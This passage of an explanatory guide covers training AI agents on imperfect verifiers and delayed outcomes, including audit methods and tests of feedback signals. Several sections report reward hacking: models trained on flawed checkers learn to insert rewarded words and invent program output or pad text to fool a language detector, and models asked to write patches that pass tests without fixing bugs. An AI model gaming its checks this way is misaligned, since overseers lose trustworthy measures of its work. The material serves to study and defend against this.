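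Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping test verdicts at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
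| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved even when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost nearly all of its ability when the verifier slightly favored wrong programs.

Rad and colleagues' model also predicts that every run with a positive $J$ will eventually reach the same accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy ones still behind. The prediction also assumes that training has no KL penalty, a common term that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. With the penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on $J$, and longer training won't close the gap between runs.

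The effect of one kind of random error is easy to derive. Suppose that with probability $p$ (now the probability of an error) the verifier reverses its verdicts on a whole group of attempts at the same task. Each reward $r_i$, which is 0 or 1, becomes $1 - r_i$, and the group's mean $\bar r$ becomes $1 - \bar r$. Each attempt's distance from the mean then changes sign:

$$(1 - r_i) - (1 - \bar r) = -(r_i - \bar r)$$

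The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage $A_i$ turns into $-A_i$. In the earlier example of five attempts at a bug fix, the passes would go from +1.22 to −1.22 and the failures from −0.82 to +0.82. Averaged over flipped and unflipped groups, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1 - 2p)A_i$$

With 10% of groups flipped, the signal keeps 80% of its strength and still points in the right direction, but with 50% flipped, there is no signal left. This agrees with the earlier formula because both error rates equal $p$ here, so $J = 1 - 2p$.

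In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran this experiment on a model with 8 billion weights, using MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They compared average test scores late in training with the 89.0 out of 100 reached by runs with correct rewards.

| Groups flipped | Signal left (1 − 2p) | Change in score, in points | 95% confidence interval |
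|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0.0 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The paper's title overstates what these intervals support. At 20% noise, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of almost three points to a small gain. The interval at 50% noise includes impossible values because the four runs differed so much. The intervals reflect only differences between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, so they would be wider for new problems.

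The tolerance also seems to depend on flipping whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual attempts instead, the final score was 86.3, compared with 88.3 for whole groups and 88.4 with no errors. Flipping 10% of individual test results gave 85.2. These two settings had only two runs each, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Suppose all 16 attempts at a task are wrong. If the verifier flips the whole group, all 16 pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If it flips one attempt, that attempt becomes the only pass in its group and gets an advantage of 3.87, so training strongly reinforces that wrong answer.

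Random errors have lowered final accuracy in other experiments too. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic. When the verifier rejected a random half of correct answers, OLMo3-7B ended at 80.0% accuracy instead of 93.5%, while Qwen3-1.7B barely changed, at 84.1% instead of 85.6%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Results also differ on whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. At equal $J$, false positives did more in Rad and colleagues' runs, but OLMo lost more accuracy from false negatives.

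So random errors are often tolerable in training, though the harm they do varies by model. They are a bigger problem in memory, because it stores individual runs and their errors don't average out.

### Systematic errors

An agent can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error in its feedback, so the error rate can change during training. A verifier that wrongly accepts 2% of an agent's work before training may wrongly accept nearly all of it afterwards, if the agent has learned to produce work that exploits the error.

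To isolate this effect, Egashira and colleagues gave Qwen and OLMo sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They planted one error at a time in that program, trained the models on its faulty grades for up to 500 steps, and used the correct program to track true accuracy. Before training, Qwen answered about 21% of the sums correctly and OLMo about 16%.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
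|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

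Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated words that confused the language detector. But an agent can't learn if it has no way to avoid the error, as when a verifier rejects every attempt at one type of task and so gives the agent no information about that type.

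When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, the models plateaued because nearly all their wrong answers were passing by about step 50. Getting the sum exactly right then earned almost no extra reward.

The two words had such different effects because the models wrote different things along with them. All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so rewarding a word also strengthens whatever usually accompanies it. The models put "Certainly" at the start and then worked through the sum as usual. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program they couldn't run and made up its output, so training replaced their arithmetic with invented results.

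Egashira and colleagues turned this explanation into a measure that they call conditional advantage:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_m}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of outputs that contain the pattern, and $a_1$ to $a_m$ are the advantages that a perfect verifier would give them. $C$ is positive if outputs with the pattern tend to be better than others for the same question. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, its true advantage is 1.73 and that of each wrong attempt is −0.58. The conditional advantage is then 0.58 for a phrase that appears in the correct attempt and one wrong attempt, and −0.58 for a phrase that appears only in wrong attempts.

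They then trained about 60 models, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The outcome depended on conditional advantage and on how often the model used the phrase before training. Four of these phrases show the main combinations:

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
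| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that went with good work led to a plateau whether they were rare or common. For phrases that went with bad work, the result depended on how common they were. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the reward for correct answers displaced it. "Reason step by" was common, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. The study gives no such figures for "python" and "Certainly", so the explanation for those words is based on reading the models' answers.

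Egashira and colleagues found that accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer led to lower final accuracy than accepting them on both sides, even though it halved the range of wrong answers that could pass. One-sided errors reward consistent over- or underestimation. This effect was not visible in the initial error rate.

The same flaw can be harmless with one model and very damaging with another. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But accepting near misses made its accuracy collapse at most of the tolerances tested, whereas the models without instruction training had only plateaued. An audit's results therefore apply only to the verifier and agent tested together, and a company should repeat the audit when it changes the model.

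These experiments used one type of task and deliberately crude errors that always worked. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and training was close to normal. A larger model with 32 billion weights showed the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse, so the results are not limited to very small models.

### Errors in real test suites

Real test suites have persistent gaps, so a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether training on such a suite does the same damage that planted errors did. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps in two sets of runs. In one set, the model earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass a separate suite of about 105 tests per task. Zhang also used this larger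 suite to score both sets of runs on 292 new tasks.

The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but made almost no difference to real ability. On the new tasks, the runs with stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The difference may be small partly because training raised the model's scores by only about two to three points with either set of tests. A loss of 0.74 points, the upper end of the interval, would still be a sizable part of that gain.

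The false passes were also hard to exploit. In the task that produced the most of them, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Untrained models already made the same mistakes. When a correct program and a wrong one both passed, they received the same advantage, so training did not favor the wrong one. The share of false passes didn't grow over 400 steps, or over 800 in a follow-up with two other models. Each gap in the checks belonged to a single task, so learning to exploit it didn't help on other tasks, whereas the word "python" worked on every question.

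Stronger models are better at exploiting gaps in tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug, for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. Rajan counted a success only if the patch behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. On 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch differed from the reference in a case that the bug report describes, which is clearer evidence of a wrong fix.

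Agents that aren't looking for gaps in the tests find fewer of them. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and gone into the training data for an open coding agent. Model reviewers judged 6.9% of these patches to be wrong fixes, along with 5.4% of those in a second training set. One of the patches judged wrong worked only for the exact path that the test used. No person checked the labels, and the 6.9% figure could be anywhere from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewer.

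The 6.9% is an estimate of how many false lessons are in the data today, while the 57.8% indicates how many tasks could produce them if training taught the agent to look for gaps. Zhang's reassuring result comes from models far too small to search as Sonnet 5.5 did, so it is weak evidence about a frontier agent in a long training run.

### How often checkers, tests and judges err

Automatic verifiers are broadly of three kinds, namely programs that compare an answer with a reference, tests that run the agent's code, and language models that judge the work. Each kind has typical errors, but the published percentages often have different denominators, so they should not be ranked.

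| Verifier | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checkers, mathematics | Correct answers rejected, on average | 7–14% |
| Rule-based answer checkers, general science | Correct answers rejected | 42–65% |
| Original MBPP tests | Passing programs that fail a larger set of tests | 15.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified tests | Tasks for which a strong model found a wrong patch that passes | 57.8% |
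| A model judge, competition mathematics | Wrong answers accepted | 33.6% |
| The same model judge | Correct answers rejected | 16.2% |

The figures for rule-based checkers and model judges come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, those for MBPP from Zhang, and those for SWE-bench from Rajan.

When answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct work, often for trivial reasons. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known correct answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four widely used checker configurations. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to cause one. Another gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, usually because it couldn't parse them. In training, a missing verdict may well count as a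 failure. Xin made the rewrites by formula, so these are not error rates for answers a model would actually write.

The same audit also found a serious false positive. One checker accepted any answer within 0.01% of the reference, so it rejected every off-by-one whole number below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 up. If an agent were reconciling invoices, this checker would accept a wrong invoice number. The checker was wrong on 16% of all the off-by-one answers, but that rate doesn't show that the errors follow a rule the agent could easily learn.

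Tests have the opposite weakness of accepting incorrect work, because a few examples rarely cover everything a program should do. But they can also reject correct work. According to Rajan, OpenAI found that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. Having a model write more tests can make this worse. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to close gaps rejected the reference fix.

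Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On the mathematics problems in the table, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives it a $J$ of about 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the model judge. One exception in the survey is a specialized judge that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. More seriously, judges can respond to superficial features of a text, and some approve responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi report that larger judges are not reliably safer.

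Plesner and colleagues trained an agent using a model to judge its work in place of tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the agent's score peaked at 70.4 and then fell to 65.2, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the agent reached 87.1, close to the 90.0 it reached with real tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct work, so the difference probably came from how much wrong work they accepted, though each judge was used in only one training run.

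The feedback's error rate also depends on the agent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents on long, multi-step tasks with a faulty verifier. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and short programs, so a company's own measurements should count for more than any published rate.

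### How to audit a verifier

Start with a sample of the agent's own recent work, on the tasks it will face, and have someone find out which results were really correct. Draw separately from the work the verifier accepted and the work it rejected. In the earlier example, the verifier passed 270 tasks and failed 730. Suppose reviewers examine 100 of each and find 30 wrong results among the passes and 1 correct result among the failures. Scaled up, that is 81 false passes and about 7 false failures:

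$$\text{TPR} \approx \frac{189}{189 + 7} \approx 0.96 \qquad \text{FPR} \approx \frac{81}{81 + 723} \approx 0.10$$

This puts $J$ at about 0.86, close to the true 0.85. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty, especially about rare errors. If reviewers find no errors among 100 results, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

The labels need checking too. When Zhang examined programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, only about half were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests or time limits. In Rajan's study, two model reviewers agreed on only 79% of the patches they both examined. Two people should independently label at least part of the sample and discuss their disagreements. Where possible, they should run the work instead of just reading it.

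The next step is to separate the false positives from the false negatives and look for patterns in each. Running the verifier again on the same work will expose flaky tests and inconsistent judges, but an error that repeats could still come from an isolated gap in the verifier. Grouping the errors by task type, format, length, wording and the tools the agent used can show whether it is part of a pattern. If long answers make up 40% of the false passes but only 10% of the other work, length is worth investigating. To locate gaps in tests before training, Zhang generated 16 solutions per task with the untrained model and counted how many passed the usual tests but failed stronger ones. This took little compute, and the count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs.

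The next step is to check whether the agent can produce the pattern that earns a false pass. The labelled sample shows how often it already does, and whether work with the pattern is better or worse than other attempts at the same tasks. Having the strongest available model search for false passes, as Rajan did, also helps, because a pattern missing from today's work may appear after more training. A pattern that earns false passes across many tasks is far more dangerous than a gap in one test.

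| What the audit finds | What to expect from training | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| J close to zero or negative | No learning, or collapse | Do not train on this signal |
| Random errors, J well above zero | Slower learning and perhaps lower final accuracy | Train, and track accuracy with a better verifier |
| Correct work rejected for its format | The agent changes its format | Train if the new format is acceptable, or fix the checker |
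| Correct work rejected for a whole type of task | No learning on that type | Leave those tasks out until the verifier can judge them |
| Wrong work accepted because of gaps in single tasks | Inflated scores, with little harm in small models so far | Fix the worst tasks and don't use the training score to measure ability |
| Wrong work accepted because of a pattern that the agent can produce across tasks | A plateau or collapse, even if the error is rare now | Do not train until the verifier no longer accepts it |

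The last row applies even when $J$ is high. A verifier with a $J$ of 0.95 and one flaw the agent can exploit repeatedly is worse for training than one with a $J$ of 0.6 and purely random errors, because training can lead the agent to exploit the flaw more often. The audit therefore needs repeating during training, with fresh samples of the agent's work.

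## Compare early signals with delayed outcomes

A test suite can accurately measure how code behaves today without showing whether that code will cause trouble in six months. The outcome people care about often arrives long after the agent has finished the task, so the next thing to check is when it arrives and what the agent learns from in the meantime.

Delay creates two problems. A learner may forget what it did or credit the wrong action for a result. And whoever runs the learner may stop waiting for the result and use a faster proxy, such as the rating a customer gives at the end of a chat. Better records can fix the first problem, but they can't fix a bad proxy.

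Logs largely solve the problem of forgetting for agents, even when a refund or a crash comes months later, but it's still hard to tell which action caused the outcome. Suppose a customer cancels in June after 40 conversations with a support agent. The log contains all 40 but doesn't show which, if any, drove the customer away. Prices, software and customers may also have changed since the early conversations, so a lesson that was accurate in January may be out of date.

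The model may have changed too. If the company replaced it in April, the June outcome describes choices that the new model might not make. Training methods partly correct for this by weighting each logged choice by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)}$$

where $a$ is the choice, $h$ is the text that preceded it, and $\pi$ is the probability each model gives to that choice. If the old model made it 20% of the time and the new one would make it 2% of the time, its weight is 0.1. The exact weight for a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps, which makes old logs of long tasks nearly useless. With a ratio of 0.8 at each of 20 steps, the weight is $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.01. Many methods therefore weight each token separately and cap the result, which is only an approximation. No such ratio corrects for a change in the customers.

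### People managing slow systems

The best-known human evidence comes from the beer game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) used it to study how people manage stock when their orders take weeks to arrive. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much beer to order from the next firm up the chain, or to brew, and wait at least three weeks for it. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1.00. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which is 4 cases a week at first and 8 from week 5.

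Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records, which left 44 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. Their teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customers never ordered more than 8 cases a week, but the factories' orders peaked at 32 on average.

To find out why, Sterman fitted each player's orders to a formula:

$$\text{order} = L + \alpha\,(T - S - \beta Q)$$

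$L$ is the demand the player expects, $T$ is a target, $S$ is the stock in hand minus unfilled orders, and $Q$ is the beer already on its way. $\alpha$ is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and $\beta$ is the share of the incoming beer the player counts. The best value of $\beta$ is 1, and the average player's was 0.34. Suppose a player is 30 cases short, ignores incoming beer ($\beta = 0$) and orders two-thirds of the shortfall each week. By the time the first delivery arrives three weeks later, the player has ordered 60 extra cases to cover a shortfall of 30.

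After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse and blamed customers for their losses, but the players' own orders had caused the swings. Every player had a written record of those orders, so forgetting was not the main problem, and an agent with a perfect log could make the same mistake. However, the experiment didn't compare long delays with short ones, and the players lacked information about one another, so we can't attribute the mistake to delay alone.

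In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992), 122 management students launched a simulated product up to five times. New capacity took about a year to arrive, and the students got accurate results after every simulated quarter. Their profit averaged less than 24% of what a naive rule earned. It rose from 13% in the first attempt to 63% in the fifth, but experience did not reduce the damage in markets where word of mouth produced a sharp boom and then a bust. The students had learned roughly how high demand would go, and they came to rely more on that memory and less on current demand. An agent's notes could easily fill up with similar lessons, which would fail in a market of a different size.

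Language models have played the beer game as well. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) found that their best setup, which included shared data and limits on orders, cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams. But results could differ widely between runs under identical conditions. These differences grew from week to week and from each firm to the next one up the chain, even when customer demand was the same. Training on the cost of the whole chain made the agents more reliable, so they can learn from delayed effects when the reward includes those effects.

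### A simulated wholesale business

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) tests whether agents notice such effects while they work. Its benchmark, SMB Bench, puts a model in charge of buying fresh produce for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning starts a new conversation, in which the model can search the company's records, read and edit its own notes, and place orders. The score is how much the value of the business has changed by the end.

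Some mistakes never appear in the records, and others take weeks to show up. A shopper who finds an empty shelf buys nothing, so the sales figures understate demand. In two-thirds of the tasks, undersupplied restaurants order less in later weeks. The agent can prevent this by switching on cover, which spends cash to buy missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

Each of the six businesses has three versions: a normal one, one in which short deliveries drive restaurants away, and one in which the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from Day 21. All three versions look identical on the first day. Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models and scored 859 runs. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule.

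| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| A program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| A script based on expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

The fixed rule uses no notes and never adapts. It estimates demand from the past two weeks, and its designers built in a correction for hours when the shelf was empty, which was one of the things the models needed to learn.

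Bansal and colleagues then examined nine of the models more closely. In 323 of these models' runs, short deliveries could drive restaurants away. The model wrote that falling orders were connected to its own short deliveries in 69 of those runs (21.4%), but it also extended cover to all six restaurant and catering customers within three days in only 12 (3.7%). Grok 4.7 wrote down the connection in 26 runs and never acted on it that quickly. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand on Day 33 and switched on cover on Day 71.

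The 3.7% doesn't measure how many runs the models handled well, because some protected customers before any harm was visible. GPT-6 Astra, for example, covered 93.5% of its customers' product lines by Day 14. The models' own forecasts are better evidence that they fail to act on what they know. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down how much of a product it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol raised their orders in only 8 of 50 cases where they had noted a need for more stock. Replaying those episodes with the missing orders placed raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

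In the normal versions, an evaluator could easily mistake a drift in behavior for learning. Between Day 14 and Day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 increased its cover by 13.2 percentage points when short deliveries drove customers away and by 25.6 points when they didn't. The first increase alone could look like a response to losing customers. None of the nine models clearly increased cover more over that period when short deliveries drove customers away.

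One run of Gemini 4 Argon is an example of good attribution. On Day 2, the model covered two customers and left four uncovered. By Day 10, the uncovered customers had roughly halved their orders after short deliveries, while the covered customers still ordered as much as before, so the model covered the other four that morning. The model had a comparison group, which the beer game's players lacked.

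SMB Bench simulates only one kind of business, and its designers kept the problems that cost a careless buyer the most. The models' notes also don't fully record why they acted. So the 3.7% is not an estimate for real companies, but the gap between what the models diagnosed and what they did is a good reason to judge an agent by its later decisions instead of its notes.

### Training on the final profit

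Bansal and colleagues also tried to train better buyers. Their first attempt used a fast proxy, rewarding a model each morning for how well it restocked onions. The daily scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell. The scores left out an order's wider effects. Products share delivery fees, stock ages from one day to the next, and money spent on onions isn't available for other goods. In early versions, the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a single 90-day run because it had no room for them.

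Copying successful buyers did not work either. The researchers trained a model on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs, and it became much better at predicting such actions. But in 24 tests, each starting from a recorded Day 60, it broke down before the end 17 times and never beat the original buyer. It may have failed because the public records contained the buyers' actions but not their private reasoning.

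The third method rewarded final profit and made it easier to attribute that profit to the model's actions. The researchers restored a business to a recorded morning between Day 60 and Day 85 and had the model run it four times from there to the end. The continuations shared the same past and the same later chance events, so any difference in profit came from what the model did after that morning. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise.

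They chose this yes-or-no reward over one measured in dollars, which had caused trouble of its own. A crashed run counted as a loss of about $65,000. Suppose one of four continuations crashes and the others each lose $20,000. If training compares each run with the average of the other three, a survivor's advantage, in thousands of dollars, is

$$-20 - \frac{-20 - 20 - 65}{3} = +15$$

Training then strongly reinforces three bad runs because a fourth was worse. Over four updates from the same starting points, the share of runs that finished fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with yes-or-no rewards. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcing bad runs.

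The researchers tested the trained version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B on a business that was not used in its training. They ran the trained and untrained versions 12 times each, with the same instructions.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Times the model switched cover off, per run | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Runs that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

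The trained model was steadier, but its gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of more than $3,700. Severe losses occurred in only two fewer runs. The model recognized the effects of empty shelves about as often as before, in roughly 85% of cases, so training seems to have made it act more consistently rather than notice more.

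The trained model learned to keep its promises to customers more consistently, but it did not learn to stock enough to do so cheaply. It spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190, and made about 90% of those purchases while affordable wholesale offers were available.

### Reflecting between two attempts

Another approach is to have the model work out what went wrong before training changes its weights. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, built this into the training loop:

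1. The model attempts a task and receives a score and some feedback.
2. If the score is low, it writes a reflection on how to improve.
3. It attempts the same task again with the reflection in its context.
4. The reflection earns whatever reward the second attempt earns, and training reinforces both accordingly.
5. If the second attempt succeeds, the model also trains to produce it from the original task alone, so that it won't need the reflection later.

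The fourth step matters most for attribution because it gives no credit to an explanation that is plausible but doesn't help. SMB Bench didn't test its agents' notes this way.

Shi and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using roughly the same amount of computation for each. FrozenLake and Sokoban are grid puzzles whose rules the models had to discover, and the models received a reward only at the end. HotpotQA contains questions that require several searches. A perfect score is 1.

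| Model and task | Ordinary training | With reflection and retry | Retry without a written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The full method did better in all six comparisons, and the written reflection helped every time. The loop also stored successful reflections in a memory for later tasks, with mixed effects. Olmo scored slightly higher at Sokoban without that memory (0.24 versus 0.20), perhaps because incorrect early reflections continued to influence later ones.

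These tasks are short, and the model can retry them immediately from the same starting point. Reflection helps the model learn faster from an outcome, but it doesn't make the outcome arrive sooner. A wholesaler can't rerun last quarter to test an explanation, so using reflection on slow outcomes requires a simulator or many similar cases.

### Five signals about one code change

Software gives an agent a series of signals about the same piece of work. Suppose a shop's payment requests sometimes time out, so a coding agent adds a line that resends them. Five months later, the payment service slows down for a day. Charges go through, but the confirmations arrive late, so the shop's software resends the requests and charges hundreds of customers twice.

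| Signal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A developer accepts the edit | Seconds | The developer has only glanced at the code |
| The tests pass | Minutes | The imitation payment service in the tests always fails before charging the card |
| A reviewer approves the change | Hours or days | The reviewer doesn't ask what happens if the charge succeeds and the confirmation is late |
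| The code is still in use | Months | The payment service has not yet had a slow day |
| Engineers trace an incident to the change | After the incident | Other changes with similar faults have not yet caused an incident |

A company like Cursor can train quickly on user reactions such as accepted edits. Each later signal reflects more of what the shop wants, but it covers fewer edits and arrives after more other things have changed.

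Passing tests is a poor guide to whether reviewers will approve a patch. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who had written them. After an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, they would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so current agents may do better.

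Approval is a poor predictor of which changes will need fixing. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. Within 30 days, 4.5% of those by agents needed a confirmed fix, and the odds were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. At merging, changes that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as those that did not, although within a project, changes with more commits (saved steps) were more likely to need one. Earlier research cited in the paper found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests, so many approvals may also involve little scrutiny. The study would have missed the shop's double charges, which appeared in the fifth month.

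How long code survives is an ambiguous measure of its quality, even after months. Developers may leave bad code alone because nobody has noticed the fault, and they may change good code to add a feature. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that bug fixes made up only 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code. The result can also depend on how researchers measure survival. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analyzed the same code in 88 ways. For the coding agent Devin, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed its code sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. Only 3 found this after researchers accounted for lines in the same project often changing together.

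An incident is the most informative signal, but someone still has to find its cause. Suppose another engineer had shortened the time limit on payment requests a week before the slow day. Both changes would have contributed to the double charges, and an automatic search might identify either one as the cause. The standard tool for finding who last changed a line could also point to someone who had only reformatted it. SZZ is a common method for tracing a bug fix to the change that introduced the bug. Research cited by Rahman and colleagues found that switching only the algorithm that compares two versions of a file changed SZZ's results for 6% to 13% of fixes.

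### Test whether the early signal predicts the late one

A company can test an early signal on work old enough for its delayed outcome to be known. It should choose the outcome and the follow-up period before looking at the results, and use the same period for every change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, for example, excluded changes without a full 30 days of follow-up, which reduced their sample for this measure from 6,774 to 4,505.

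The comparison should be between similar pieces of work. Suppose a company wants to reward its agent for quick approvals and checks which of 4,000 merged changes needed a fix within six months:

| | Small changes | Large changes | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | 75 of 2,500 (3%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | 120 of 3,000 (4%) |
| Slow approval | 15 of 500 (3%) | 45 of 500 (9%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

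Reviewers approve small changes faster, which can make quick approval seem to predict better code. That link disappears once the company separates small changes from large ones. Differences between projects and between parts of a program can mislead in the same way. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether developers would modify agents' code than the code itself was.

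Rare outcomes require a lot of data. If 4.5% of changes need a fix, 200 changes will produce about nine fixes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4.5% and 3%, a company needs roughly 2,500 changes in each group. A smaller company may have to measure a more common outcome, or have engineers inspect a sample of old changes for faults that have not yet caused trouble.

Even a signal that predicts well today may stop predicting well once the agent trains on it. An agent rewarded for quick approvals could learn to split its work into small pieces without improving it. The company should therefore train one version of the agent on the early signal, keep another untrained, randomly assign similar tasks to both, and wait for the late outcomes. If the early score rises but the late outcome does not improve, as happened with the onions, the signal is not a safe reward.

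## Find the cases on which the agent never gets feedback

Accurate, prompt feedback can still mislead an agent if it covers only some of the agent's decisions. The next check is to list the actions the agent can take on a task and find out which of them ever lead to feedback.

In an invented example, an agent handles 1,000 refund requests for an online shop. It approves 400, 40 of them wrongly, and refuses 600, 240 of them wrongly.

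| | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 360 | 40 | 400 | 90% |
| Refused | 360 | 240 | 600 | 60% |
| All requests | 720 | 280 | 1,000 | 72% |

The shop's accountants check every approval, because approvals cost money, but nobody checks the refusals. They therefore put the agent's accuracy at 90%, when it is 72% across approvals and refusals combined. Checking more approvals would only make them more confident in the 90% figure. From the approvals alone, they can tell only that overall accuracy is between 36%, if every refusal was wrong, and 96%, if every refusal was right.

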